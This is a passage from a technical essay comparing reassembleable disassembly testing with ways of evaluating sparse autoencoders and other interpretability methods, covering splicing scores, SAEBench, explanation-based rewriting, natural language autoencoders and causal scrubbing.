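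The output comparison also missed errors until Patel tested more programs. He first ran the scheduler on seven hand-written programs, and for a long time all seven passed. When he ran it on 300 programs, 41 gave wrong results.

Testing more inputs also helped. Reading a register too early changes the result only if the old value differs from the new one, so one input gives only one chance to notice the error. When Patel added a second, third and fourth input pattern, he found that *basalt* had treated the carry bit of an addition as something the instruction reads, when the instruction actually writes it. *basalt* had passed every earlier test, including the output comparison, with this error present.

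Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, criticise a weaker version of the same test. Developers of systems that write GPU programs with language models often accept a program if its output is close to a reference output on a few random inputs of one fixed shape. Shah and Shrestha point out that a program that passes can still return an ordinary number where the right answer is NaN, the floating-point code for an undefined result. Patel's comparison requires an exact match, but it also depends on the inputs he chose.

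Patel's checker went through a similar cycle on NVIDIA's libraries. It reported 6,593 errors on the first 250 programs. He took these to be false alarms, since one of the programs was a JPEG decoder that had never returned a wrong pixel. Corrections brought the count to zero, but it rose to 940 when he extended the test to 2,762 programs. It returned to zero after 13 corrections in total.

That last zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because Patel assumed that NVIDIA's schedules were right and corrected the checker until it agreed with them. If the libraries had contained a real fault, he would have loosened the checker to accept it. A checker that never flagged anything would also score zero, although the result does show that one set of rules can fit more than ten million dependencies between instructions.

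To rule that out, Patel tried to break 233 programs with working schedules by shortening one wait in each. The checker flagged all 79 programs that gave wrong results on the GPU. An early version had missed 34 of them. This experiment tests the checker against the hardware instead of NVIDIA's compiler, though Patel has run it on only one graphics card.

### Changing the code before reassembling it

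Some disassembly mistakes do no harm until someone edits the program. On a Kepler GPU, each scheduling word sets the waiting times for the next seven instructions by position. If a disassembly keeps that word as a single raw number, the unchanged program reassembles exactly. But if a programmer inserts an instruction into the group, the later waiting times apply to the wrong instructions. Hayes and colleagues avoid this by keeping each waiting time beside its instruction.

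Addresses cause the same problem on a much larger scale. Researchers have studied this mainly on ordinary processors, where they call the goal reassembleable disassembly, meaning text that someone can edit and then assemble into a working program. The main difficulty is that a number in machine code can be either a quantity or the address of some code or data, with the same bits in both cases.

Suppose a program contains the number `0x401000`, which could be an address or the quantity 4,198,400. When a programmer inserts 16 bytes before that address, the number has to become `0x401010` if it is an address but stay the same if it is a quantity. A disassembler that mistakes one for the other still passes a byte comparison on the unchanged program, because nothing has moved and both readings give the same number. The mistake appears only after the edit, when the program jumps to the wrong place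 or computes with the wrong quantity.

Deciding which numbers are addresses is called symbolization. *Datalog Disassembly* (Flores-Montoya and Schulte, 2019) gives an example from wget, a program that downloads files. A loop reads 26 values from a table, each 24 bytes after the last. Its counter starts at −624 and rises to zero, and on each pass the code adds the counter to `0x45D328` to find the next value. The loop ends before it reads anything at `0x45D328`, so that address may belong to the next item in memory after the table. If a tool treated the number as a reference to that item, the reassembled program would work until someone inserted data between the table and the item.

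*Uroboros*, a tool from 2015, uses rules of thumb to make these decisions. It distinguishes four cases, depending on whether the number is in code or data and whether it would point to code or data. *Ramblr* (2017) reported that existing tools broke 15% to 60% of the programs they rewrote, and claimed a success rate above 98% for its own, more elaborate analysis.

Flores-Montoya and Schulte then built Ddisasm, which weighs several kinds of evidence about what each number represents. A number gains points as a possible address if, for example, it leads to the start of an instruction or fits the spacing of the program's memory reads. Ddisasm chooses the interpretation with the most points. It must also work out where each instruction begins, because instructions on these processors vary in length and almost any string of bytes is a valid instruction. Neither problem has a general solution,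 so Ddisasm will sometimes be wrong.

To find out how often this happens, Flores-Montoya and Schulte inserted no-op instructions at regular intervals, reassembled the program and ran the tests that came with it. The added instructions shift the code after them, so any address that Ddisasm had mistaken for a quantity would now lead to the wrong place.

They used 106 programs from Coreutils (a collection of basic Unix commands), 25 other real applications, and 69 programs from a hacking competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Compiling these 200 programs with seven compilers and five or six optimisation settings gave 7,658 executables. They also checked the symbolization directly, against records in which a compiler can list which numbers are addresses.

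Ddisasm succeeded on more than 99.7% of the executables in both comparisons, whereas Ramblr succeeded on about 80% in one and 59% in the other, well below the 98% that *Ramblr* had claimed. The two evaluations used different collections of executables, so neither figure is a general success rate. Results for such tools depend heavily on which compilers and settings the testers include.

Moving the code makes the test much harder to pass by accident, but the test suites still run only part of each program, so a wrong address in a routine that handles a rare error could go unnoticed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Reassembly is Hard*, formally define the types of error and look for them without running the programs. A compiler can write out its own assembly text, in which addresses appear as named labels, before it produces machine code. SoftSec-KAIST's *Reassessor*, the paper's accompanying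 tool, compares this text with the text that a reassembler recovers from the finished executable. The public version of their benchmark uses 122 programs, 107 from Coreutils and 15 from Binutils, a set of tools for working with executables.

This comparison can find errors that a byte comparison and a test suite both miss. Suppose the compiler wrote an address as `table + 0x42`. The executable contains only the sum, say `0x10042`, and a reassembler might attach that number to a different item at that address. The resulting program has the same bytes and works normally, but the label differs from the compiler's. Because the method requires the compiler's text, it can measure how often a reassembler goes wrong on programs with known source code, but it can't certify the output when the source code is missing, which is when people most need a reassembler.

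Other tools keep an edited program working without deciding which numbers are addresses. One of them, MULTIVERSE, treats every position in the code as a possible start of an instruction. When the running program computes a jump's destination, extra code looks up where that destination has moved. Flores-Montoya and Schulte acknowledge that this approach offers stronger guarantees for arbitrary programs than theirs. But the rewritten programs are larger and slower, and the extra lookups probably make them harder to analyse. MULTIVERSE is safer partly because it doesn't try to identify which numbers are addresses. Ddisasm does try, so a reader can learn more from its output about how the original program works.

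## The view that spliced loss is already a functional test

When developers can't compare two programs byte by byte, they can run both and compare the outputs. SAE researchers can do something similar, called splicing, in which they run a language model on some text, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the model still predicts the next token about as well as before, the reconstruction has kept most of the information the later layers need.

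On this view, interpretability already has a test of behavioural equivalence. The test gives a score instead of a pass or fail, which suits neural networks because they usually tolerate small errors.

### The case for splicing

Squared reconstruction error treats every direction in an activation alike, whether or not the later layers use it. With splicing, a small error in a direction those layers depend on raises the loss much more than a large error in one they don't use. Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance which errors matter, the way Clark did when he excused individual bits in Mesa's tests.

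The later layers are also an outside reference, which an SAE's jointly trained encoder and decoder otherwise lack. The model's own training fixed these layers beforehand, and an ordinary SAE's training doesn't use their response to an activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that researchers can therefore use these downstream effects to validate the features. If an SAE had learned only patterns in the text that the model never uses, splicing would give a poor result.

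The argument from tolerance starts with how badly machine code copes with errors. Suppose an assembler got 99.9% of bits right, with independent errors. The chance that all 128 bits of an instruction were correct would be

$$0.999^{128} \approx 0.88$$

An assembler with 99.9% accuracy per bit would be useless. It would assemble about 28% of ten-instruction programs without errors, and only about one in 365,000 programs of 100 instructions.

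If every number in an activation is off by 0.1%, the whole vector is off by 0.1% of its length, whether it has ten numbers or ten thousand. The later layers apply continuous functions to it, so a small enough error changes the predicted probabilities only slightly. A test that required exact agreement would reject many reconstructions for differences that have no practical effect.

This argument is sound for small errors, but it doesn't establish that SAE errors are small enough. It also applies to probabilities, not to the text a model writes. If splicing had a 1% chance of changing the model's chosen token at each step, again independently, only about 37% of 100-token answers would stay the same. The usual loss measurement doesn't capture this, because it uses existing text and gives the model the correct earlier tokens whatever it predicted. A defender of splicing can reply that a different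 token is often just as good, which is plausible for ordinary prose but less so for a calculation or a line of code.

### Scores for the activation

The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE) over *K* tokens:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\mathbf{x}_k - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_k\|^2$$

MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by the error of always guessing the mean activation. One minus the result is the explained variance.

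Readers have to interpret both scores together with L0, the average number of active features per token, because an SAE that can use more features at once can reconstruct activations more easily. A low error is therefore impressive only if L0 is also low. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

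### Scores for the model's predictions

The other scores come from running the model. Its cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token:

$$H = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position *k*. Researchers measure this loss three times: with the original activation (H_orig), with the reconstruction (H\*), and with the activation replaced by zeros (H₀), which they call zero ablation. The increase in loss is

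$$\Delta H = H^* - H_{orig}$$

and the loss recovered is

$$\frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{orig}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta H}{H_0 - H_{orig}}$$

Loss recovered is 1 if splicing doesn't increase the loss and 0 if it increases the loss as much as deleting the activation does. A high score can be misleading. If deleting the activation greatly increases the loss, the denominator in the right-hand form is large, and even a substantial increase from splicing lowers the score only slightly.

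Both scores consider only the probability of the correct token. KL divergence compares the original model's whole distribution *P* over possible next tokens with the spliced model's distribution *Q*:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is about 0.42. Averaging losses also lets better predictions cancel worse ones, which can't happen with KL divergence because it is never negative. This makes KL divergence the better measure of whether the model behaves as it did before, rather than whether it predicts text equally well.

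### What 96% can mean

Suppose a model's loss is 2.50 normally, 9.50 with the activation set to zero, and 2.78 with the reconstruction spliced in. The loss recovered is

$$\frac{9.50 - 2.78}{9.50 - 2.50} = \frac{6.72}{7.00} = 0.96$$

The loss has risen by 0.28, so the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) has fallen by about a quarter, from 8.2% to 6.2% (e^−0.28 ≈ 0.76). That is a larger drop than a score of 96% suggests.

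The score also depends on the choice of baseline. Some researchers replace the activation by its mean instead of by zeros, which usually does less damage. If the loss with mean ablation were 7.00, the same SAE would score

$$\frac{7.00 - 2.78}{7.00 - 2.50} = \frac{4.22}{4.50} \approx 0.94$$

The SAE and the model's predictions haven't changed. Readers can't calculate the increase in loss from the percentage alone, so a paper should also report the three losses.

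### How researchers came to use these scores

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations inside the MLP of a one-layer model. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They looked for a single number that would measure how well an SAE was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they used a combination of reconstruction error, counts of how often features were active, toy models and their own inspection of the features.

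Splicing in Bricken and colleagues' main SAE, which had 4,096 features, recovered 79% of the loss. Another SAE, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. They thought the 79% measured "something real", because removing individual features changed the model's predictions in the expected ways. But they said the question they were least able to answer was how much of the MLP their features explain. They expected a long tail of features, so each further gain in loss recovered would take more features than the last.

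In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer. Each had fewer than 300 active features on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance. They had no gold standard for judging an SAE, so they used its training loss as a proxy, because SAEs with a low training loss tended to have interpretable features. In research notes from April 2024, members of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the relationship between an SAE's loss and its usefulness is imperfect and may break down at sufficient scale.

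Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and objected to using loss recovered to measure its quality. Their SAE worked on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of the model adds its output. Setting an MLP's activations to zero removes one contribution to that vector, but setting the residual stream itself to zero erases everything the model has computed so far. The loss becomes so high that even a very poor reconstruction gets a high score. So the 79% from Bricken and colleagues, which is an MLP score, isn't comparable to a score from the residual stream.

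Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much computation it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced one. For GPT-4 with their SAE, it was 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4, although the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

These two figures are compatible because a language model's loss falls slowly as training computation increases. Suppose that each tenfold cut in training computation raised the loss by 0.2. The SAE in the worked example raises the loss by 0.28, so although it recovers 96% of the loss, the spliced model would have the same loss as a model trained with about 4% of the original computation.

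The computation figure is easier to interpret than loss recovered, since people have some idea of how a model trained with a tenth of the computation compares with the original. It is harder to obtain, because researchers need to know how loss varies with training computation for that family of models. A model with a spliced layer may also make different mistakes from a smaller model with the same average loss. Still, the figure weakens the claim that splicing has already shown near-equivalence. The spliced GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, and much of what makes a leading model interesting is what it can do that predecessors trained with less computation couldn't.

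### Training on the model's output

If the effect on the model's predictions is what matters, researchers could train an SAE on that effect directly. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to minimise the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and spliced models, instead of the distance between the activation and its reconstruction. These end-to-end SAEs explain the same amount of the model's performance as ordinary SAEs with significantly fewer active features per input and fewer features in total.

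This supports part of the view. Ordinary SAEs evidently use some of their features to represent aspects of the activation that hardly affect the output, and a functional measure can direct training away from those aspects.

But end-to-end training also removes some of the independence that made splicing persuasive. The later layers are an outside check on an ordinary SAE because they play no part in its training. An end-to-end SAE is trained until those layers give the right output, much as Patel adjusted his checker until it agreed with NVIDIA's schedules. Testing on new text can still show whether the result generalises, but not whether the SAE has rebuilt the original activation, because KL divergence alone doesn't distinguish between vectors that lead to the same predictions.

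### Recent scores and the size of the errors

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports both loss recovered and relative error, which is the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the activation. The results below are for standard SAEs with 64 active features per token, spliced into the residual streams of four open language models.

| Model | Layer | Relative error | Loss recovered |
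|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3 | 0.342 | 94.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8 | 0.332 | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 0.489 | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 | 0.591 | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 | 0.568 | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 | 0.499 | 95.8% |

At a middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B, the SAE's reconstruction error was almost half as long as the activation, yet splicing recovered 98.3% of the loss. Mendoza-Smith also tested a compressed SAE at that layer, in which each dictionary direction has only seven non-zero numbers. Its error was about three quarters as long as the activation, and it recovered 82.8% of the loss.

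The high scores would strongly support the argument from tolerance if they were high because the later layers tolerate the errors. But they may be high because deleting the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Loss recovered can't distinguish these explanations, but the increase in loss could. The SAEs were also trained on only 200,000 activations, compared with the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used, so the table doesn't show the best achievable scores.

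The table gives clearer evidence that relative error does not reliably track function across models. Pythia-70M has a much smaller relative error than the middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B, but its loss recovered is lower. Within one model, the two kinds of score can agree closely. Gao and colleagues varied the size of their SAEs at a fixed L0 and found that MSE had a clean power-law relationship with both KL divergence and the increase in loss. The relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active features after training. Allowing many more active features than in training made the MSE substantially worse but had a milder effect on the model's predictions.

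The direction of an error matters as well as its length. Braun and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, who changed a model's activations and measured how much its output changed. The output was more sensitive to changes along SAE features than along other directions, including those found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. A large error in one direction can therefore affect the output less than a smaller error in another. This is a good reason to run the model instead of measuring distances, though it also means that tolerance of SAE errors has to be tested each time. Whether those errors contain computation that the features miss is a separate question.

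An SAE can also fail the splicing test. At layer 5 of Pythia-70M, the standard SAE had a loss recovered below zero, meaning the model predicted text better with no activation than with the reconstruction. Mendoza-Smith attributed this to the layer rather than to any one SAE design, and left that layer out of the main comparison.

### Whether a good score predicts anything else

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared the loss-recovered metric with seven other measures of SAE quality. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with L0 from 20 to 1,000.

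Some of the other measures test whether a single feature detects a known concept, or whether a language model can describe what a feature responds to. Others change features. In one, a classifier that should recognise people's professions has also learned to rely on their gender. The researchers set a few gender-related features to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. In another, called RAVEL, they try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

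Loss recovered did not reliably predict these results. Among the largest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with L0 below 100, the BatchTopK design recovered the most loss. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy, ranked fifth of seven. But in the usual range of L0, they were the best design on five of the eight measures, including the profession test and RAVEL. The original ReLU design recovered the least loss, but was best at detecting concepts with a single feature when L0 was above 200.

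A similar mismatch appeared as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Loss recovered generally rose for every design, but scores on the profession test fell for most designs; Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Choosing an SAE by loss recovered alone would have meant picking a large BatchTopK dictionary instead of the one that separated concepts best.

Brzozowski and Chung also found a mismatch in a smaller comparison. Their training method improved loss recovered at every sparsity level they tried, but on the profession test with Gemma-2-2B, standard training was slightly better when L0 was 110 or less. They describe reconstruction quality as a proxy that doesn't measure whether features are useful.

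Some of the evidence is positive. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of features in SAEs for GPT-2 small, their other measures generally improved along with reconstruction. These included how well a single feature could predict the labels in 61 datasets and how few output tokens a feature affected. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE, which fits both the positive and the negative results.

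It is also unclear how far the other measures can be trusted. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six evaluations of SAE quality from SAEBench, though not loss recovered. It uses a synthetic model built from about 16,000 known features, so the researchers can check whether each score tracks an SAE's true quality. No one can make that check on a real language model, so when loss recovered disagrees with another measure, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

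Defenders of splicing can also reply that most of the other measures test whether features match human concepts or can be changed cleanly, not whether the spliced model behaves like the original. Reassembly can't detect a consistently misnamed instruction either, and this isn't considered a fault in the byte comparison. Similarly, an SAE can pass a functional test and still be hard to interpret.

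On this reply, splicing is still a functional test, but passing it isn't enough for interpretability. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token. It could hold a separate direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly, while revealing no structure. Like a disassembly made entirely of raw instructions, it would copy the original without explaining it. Showing that a real SAE with low error has found the right features requires separate evidence.

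### Splicing in the explanations

Researchers can make the test more demanding by using it to check their explanations of the features. They write an explanation of each feature, use it to predict how active the feature will be, decode the predictions into an activation, and splice that into the model. A vague or mistaken explanation would then raise the loss, even if the SAE reconstructs well.

Bricken and colleagues considered this but found it too expensive. They estimated that having a language model predict 100,000 features over a single 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

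Gao and colleagues used a method that needs less compute on GPT-2 small. For each feature, a program collects short patterns of tokens that activate it, with wildcards where any token will do, and these are used in place of a written explanation. When activations were predicted from these patterns, the model did better than an explanation based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the loss was lower for SAEs with more features and fewer active at once. The result is modest because token patterns can express only simple explanations. But it answers the objection about infinite dictionaries, since a feature that no one can describe would contribute little to the score.

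### Rare inputs

Average loss can stay low even if splicing ruins the model's predictions on unusual text. Only 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data were Arabic script. If splicing raised the loss by 3 on every Arabic token and changed nothing else, the typical probability of the correct token in Arabic text would fall to a twentieth of its previous value, but the average loss would rise by only 0.0039. With the losses in the worked example, loss recovered would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

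Patel's totals for *basalt* have the same weakness, but a rejected instruction is visible there even if it occurs once in a million, whereas a bad reconstruction is averaged with the others.

The closest domain-level evidence comes from the 4,096-feature SAE from Bricken and colleagues. It had several features for Arabic script, so training on average error had not made it ignore this domain, even though the script was so rare. The main Arabic feature was inactive on some instances of the prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature was active on exactly those instances. When the researchers removed the main feature, predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while those of some punctuation improved.

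That is encouraging, but it is only one domain, and Bricken and colleagues say they chose their examples partly because they were easy to analyse. Arabic text is also easier for an SAE to learn than something like a rare pattern of reasoning spread across ordinary English, because Arabic tokens look so different from other tokens. The effect of removing a feature shows that the model uses it, but not how much of the model's ability in Arabic survives splicing. To find that out, researchers would have to measure the loss on Arabic text separately.

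Enlarging the random sample would help only slowly. Mendoza-Smith tested on 5,000 tokens from the Pile, a text collection that Bricken and colleagues also used. If 0.13% of the tokens were Arabic, that sample would contain six or seven of them. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens and acknowledge that these may be too short to show a model's most interesting behaviour, so even a very large sample of such passages could miss that behaviour.

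Splicing can handle these cases. Researchers can collect text from a rare domain, report the increase in loss and the KL divergence on that text separately, and list the worst tokens as well as the average. A high loss recovered on mixed text supports the narrower claim that the SAE preserves most of what the model needs for the kinds of text that dominate the sample.

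## The view that interpretability needs a stricter test, and the candidates for one

Splicing puts the SAE's own feature strengths back into the model, so researchers' interpretations of the features don't affect the score. If they swapped the labels of an "Arabic script" feature and a "cooking verbs" feature, the loss recovered wouldn't change. A byte comparison doesn't test instruction names either, but NVIDIA's disassembler supplies those, whereas SAE researchers have to come up with the labels themselves.

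On the stricter view, someone who understands part of a network should be able to replace it with something built only from their explanation, without changing the network's behavior. Gao and colleagues did this in a limited way when they predicted feature strengths from token patterns. Other researchers have rebuilt parts of a network from explanations, swapped activations that should be interchangeable if an explanation is correct, split the weights into parts that add up to the original weights, and proved bounds on a model's accuracy.

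### Writing the weights by hand

The most direct approach is to write the replacement by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021) for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. A curve detector is a neuron that responds to a curved line at a particular orientation. They worked out from the network's weights how earlier neurons for lines and edges combine into these detectors. They then wrote a small program to set the weights of a new network with hundreds of neurons across five layers.

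The hand-written detectors responded to synthetic curves approximately as the original ones did, across a range of radii and orientations.

This tests understanding more directly than splicing does, because the program contained only rules that the researchers could write down. If they had misunderstood how edges combine into curves, the artificial neurons would probably have responded to the wrong shapes.

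The weak point is the choice of images, because two detectors can agree on clean synthetic lines but disagree on a curve made of fur or feathers. When the match is only approximate, it is also unclear how large a difference would count as a failure. But the researchers based their design on the structure of the original weights instead of fitting it to the responses, so the agreement is unlikely to be an accident.

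The approach takes a lot of work for a small group of neurons. A study of individual neurons can also miss curve detectors spread over several of them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) examines this problem using SAEs trained on the same network.

### Predicting features from their descriptions

No one could write the weights for tens of thousands of language-model features by hand, so Paulo and Belrose automated the work in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025). They started with a transcoder, which has the same parts as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Theirs replaced the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M and had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on each token.

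For each feature, a language model read passages that activated it and wrote a one-sentence explanation. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, then used the explanation to rate how active the feature should be on the last token of a new passage. Doing this for every feature on 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions. Paulo and Belrose decoded the predicted strengths into a vector and put it into Pythia in place of the MLP's output.

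The raw predictions were far too high, so they first rescaled them. They kept the order of each feature's predictions but changed the values to match how often and how strongly the feature really activates. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, only the highest thousandth of its predictions stay above zero.

They compared the resulting losses with those of earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through training:

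| What replaced the MLP's output | Share of Pythia's training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its true feature strengths | 25% |
| Transcoder with every strength predicted from an explanation | 10–15% |
| A vector of zeros | About the same as with predicted strengths |

The explanations failed the test because they did no better than the zeros. A predictor that used no explanations and marked every feature inactive would have had only slightly higher loss. Without the rescaling, the rewritten model performed like a barely trained one. Paulo and Belrose repeated the experiment with an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer and got similar results.

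They attribute the failure mainly to low specificity, which is the share of inactive features that the predictor correctly calls inactive. On each token 32,736 features are inactive, so even with a specificity of 99% the predictor would wrongly activate about 327 of them, ten times the number of features that should be active. The average measured specificity was around 80%, which implies more than 6,500 false activations per token. Reducing these to 32 would require a specificity of 99.9%. An explanation such as "words about food" may describe a feature's strongest examples well but still fail to exclude thousands of passages in which the feature is inactive.

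One objection is that Llama 3 8B may have misapplied good explanations. Calibration also affected the result. When Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions using the true activity on the test passages, the rewritten model did better than the one with zeros. That isn't a fair pass, because the test should withhold this information, but they expect more calibration data to have a similar effect.

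A stronger predictor might therefore do better with the same sentences. However, explanations that scored well on an existing quality measure also had higher specificity, which suggests that the wording matters too. The experiment is good evidence against using one-sentence explanations in this way, but weaker evidence about what longer ones could achieve. It also shows how much splicing can leave out, since the same transcoder did clearly better with its own feature strengths than with strengths predicted from the explanations people would read.

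### Putting an activation into words and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which has no feature dictionary and uses ordinary text as its code. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, takes an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, is cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads the paragraphs and produces a vector.

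Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the two copies on summaries of the text that preceded each activation, which gave an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the copies together. The reconstructor learned to match the original activation more closely, and the verbalizer received a higher reward when its text led to a smaller error. After this joint training, explained variance reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

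Here the reconstructor must rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. But the objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. The verbalizer could in principle encode the activation in spelling or word order instead of meaning. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. These changes reduced explained variance only slightly, so most of the information is probably in the meaning of the text.

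Even so, the verbalizer's text may have the wrong meaning. If the verbalizer wrote "rabbit" whenever the model was representing a mouse, the reconstructor could learn to treat "rabbit" as mouse, and reconstruction would work just as well with "lapin" in a French translation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to NLAs on these grounds in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a false account of what the activation does.

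Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The original text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gave his surname as "Gellell" and then "Ellzell". Both are false, but they share a run of letters with Grizzell and could well have helped the reconstructor.

Lek and colleagues also measured how common false claims are by having a language model split each explanation into separate claims and check them against the original text. In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. The explanations were still informative, since a judge who saw only the explanation could choose the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

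Better reconstruction didn't fix this. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects rose along with explained variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their own NLAs stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner that is close to the case of the renamed instructions. In it, NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but their explanations differed in plausibility.

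An explanation that makes a false claim about the input may still describe the activation accurately, because the model can represent the input incorrectly. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling an implausible explanation false. If the explanation of an activation from a baking recipe mentions dogs, the underlying computation probably has nothing to do with dogs, but no one can rule out that it does.

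Another problem is that reconstruction can give no credit for true information. NLAs scale every activation to length one. Lek and colleagues prove that the lowest expected squared error for an explanation is then

$$2 - 2\,\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|$$

where **μ** is the average of the activations that the explanation could refer to. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows it down to east or west has ruled out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the expected error is 2 with or without the explanation. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal that rewards such information. In their tests it limited the growth of false claims while keeping most of the gain in usefulness.

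Defenders of NLAs have some evidence that the text's meaning matters. On average, deleting a true claim worsens reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the trend as noisy.

They also edited explanations, which is a stronger test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet that began with a man grabbing a carrot, the NLA's explanation included a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrot to cheese throughout the explanation, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped writing "rabbit". The edit succeeded about half the time, with endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

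This resembles inserting instructions into a disassembled program, because a description that only copies the original is unlikely to still work after an edit. It shows that the edited words have roughly the right effect on the model. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits establish a causal link, but they point out that in a similar experiment on rewards, the activation might be a belief, a record of the instructions or a disposition to answer in a certain way. All of these would respond to the same edit.

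NLAs also work less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering reasoning models, trained an NLA starting from web documents and found that it reconstructed activations from reasoning much less accurately than those from web pages and chats.

### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Researchers can also test an explanation without building a replacement. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes swapping activations that the explanation implies are interchangeable. If the explanation is right, the model should do its task as well as before.

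In Redwood Research's example, a model receives three numbers and outputs true or false. The hypothesis has four parts:

- Part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3.
- Part B checks whether the second number is greater than 3.
- Part D checks whether A or B found a number greater than 3.
- Part C and the third number don't matter.

A should do the same thing on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The researcher can therefore run the model on the first input with A's activation from the second. The same swap isn't allowed for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. It is allowed for D, because in each input at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input.

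The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that matters, it picks a random input that is equivalent under the hypothesis and uses the activation from that input. For the other parts, it uses activations from any random input. A single run can therefore combine activations from many inputs. The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average loss with that of the unchanged model.

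Suppose the model works as described, but the researcher wrongly thinks that A checks for numbers greater than 6. This hypothesis treats (5, 0, 7) and (2, 1, 4) as equivalent for A, because neither 5 nor 2 is greater than 6. The correct answer for the first input is true, since 5 is greater than 3. If A's activation on the first input is replaced with its activation on the second, D no longer receives any sign of a number greater than 3, so the model answers false. The loss goes up, and the researcher learns that the threshold is wrong.

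Redwood Research prefers swapping activations to setting them to zero. A part of the network may never output zero in normal use, so zeroing it could make the rest of the model fail just because it receives an unusual value. A swapped activation has all the usual properties of that part's output, but no longer depends on the model's input in ways that are irrelevant under the hypothesis.

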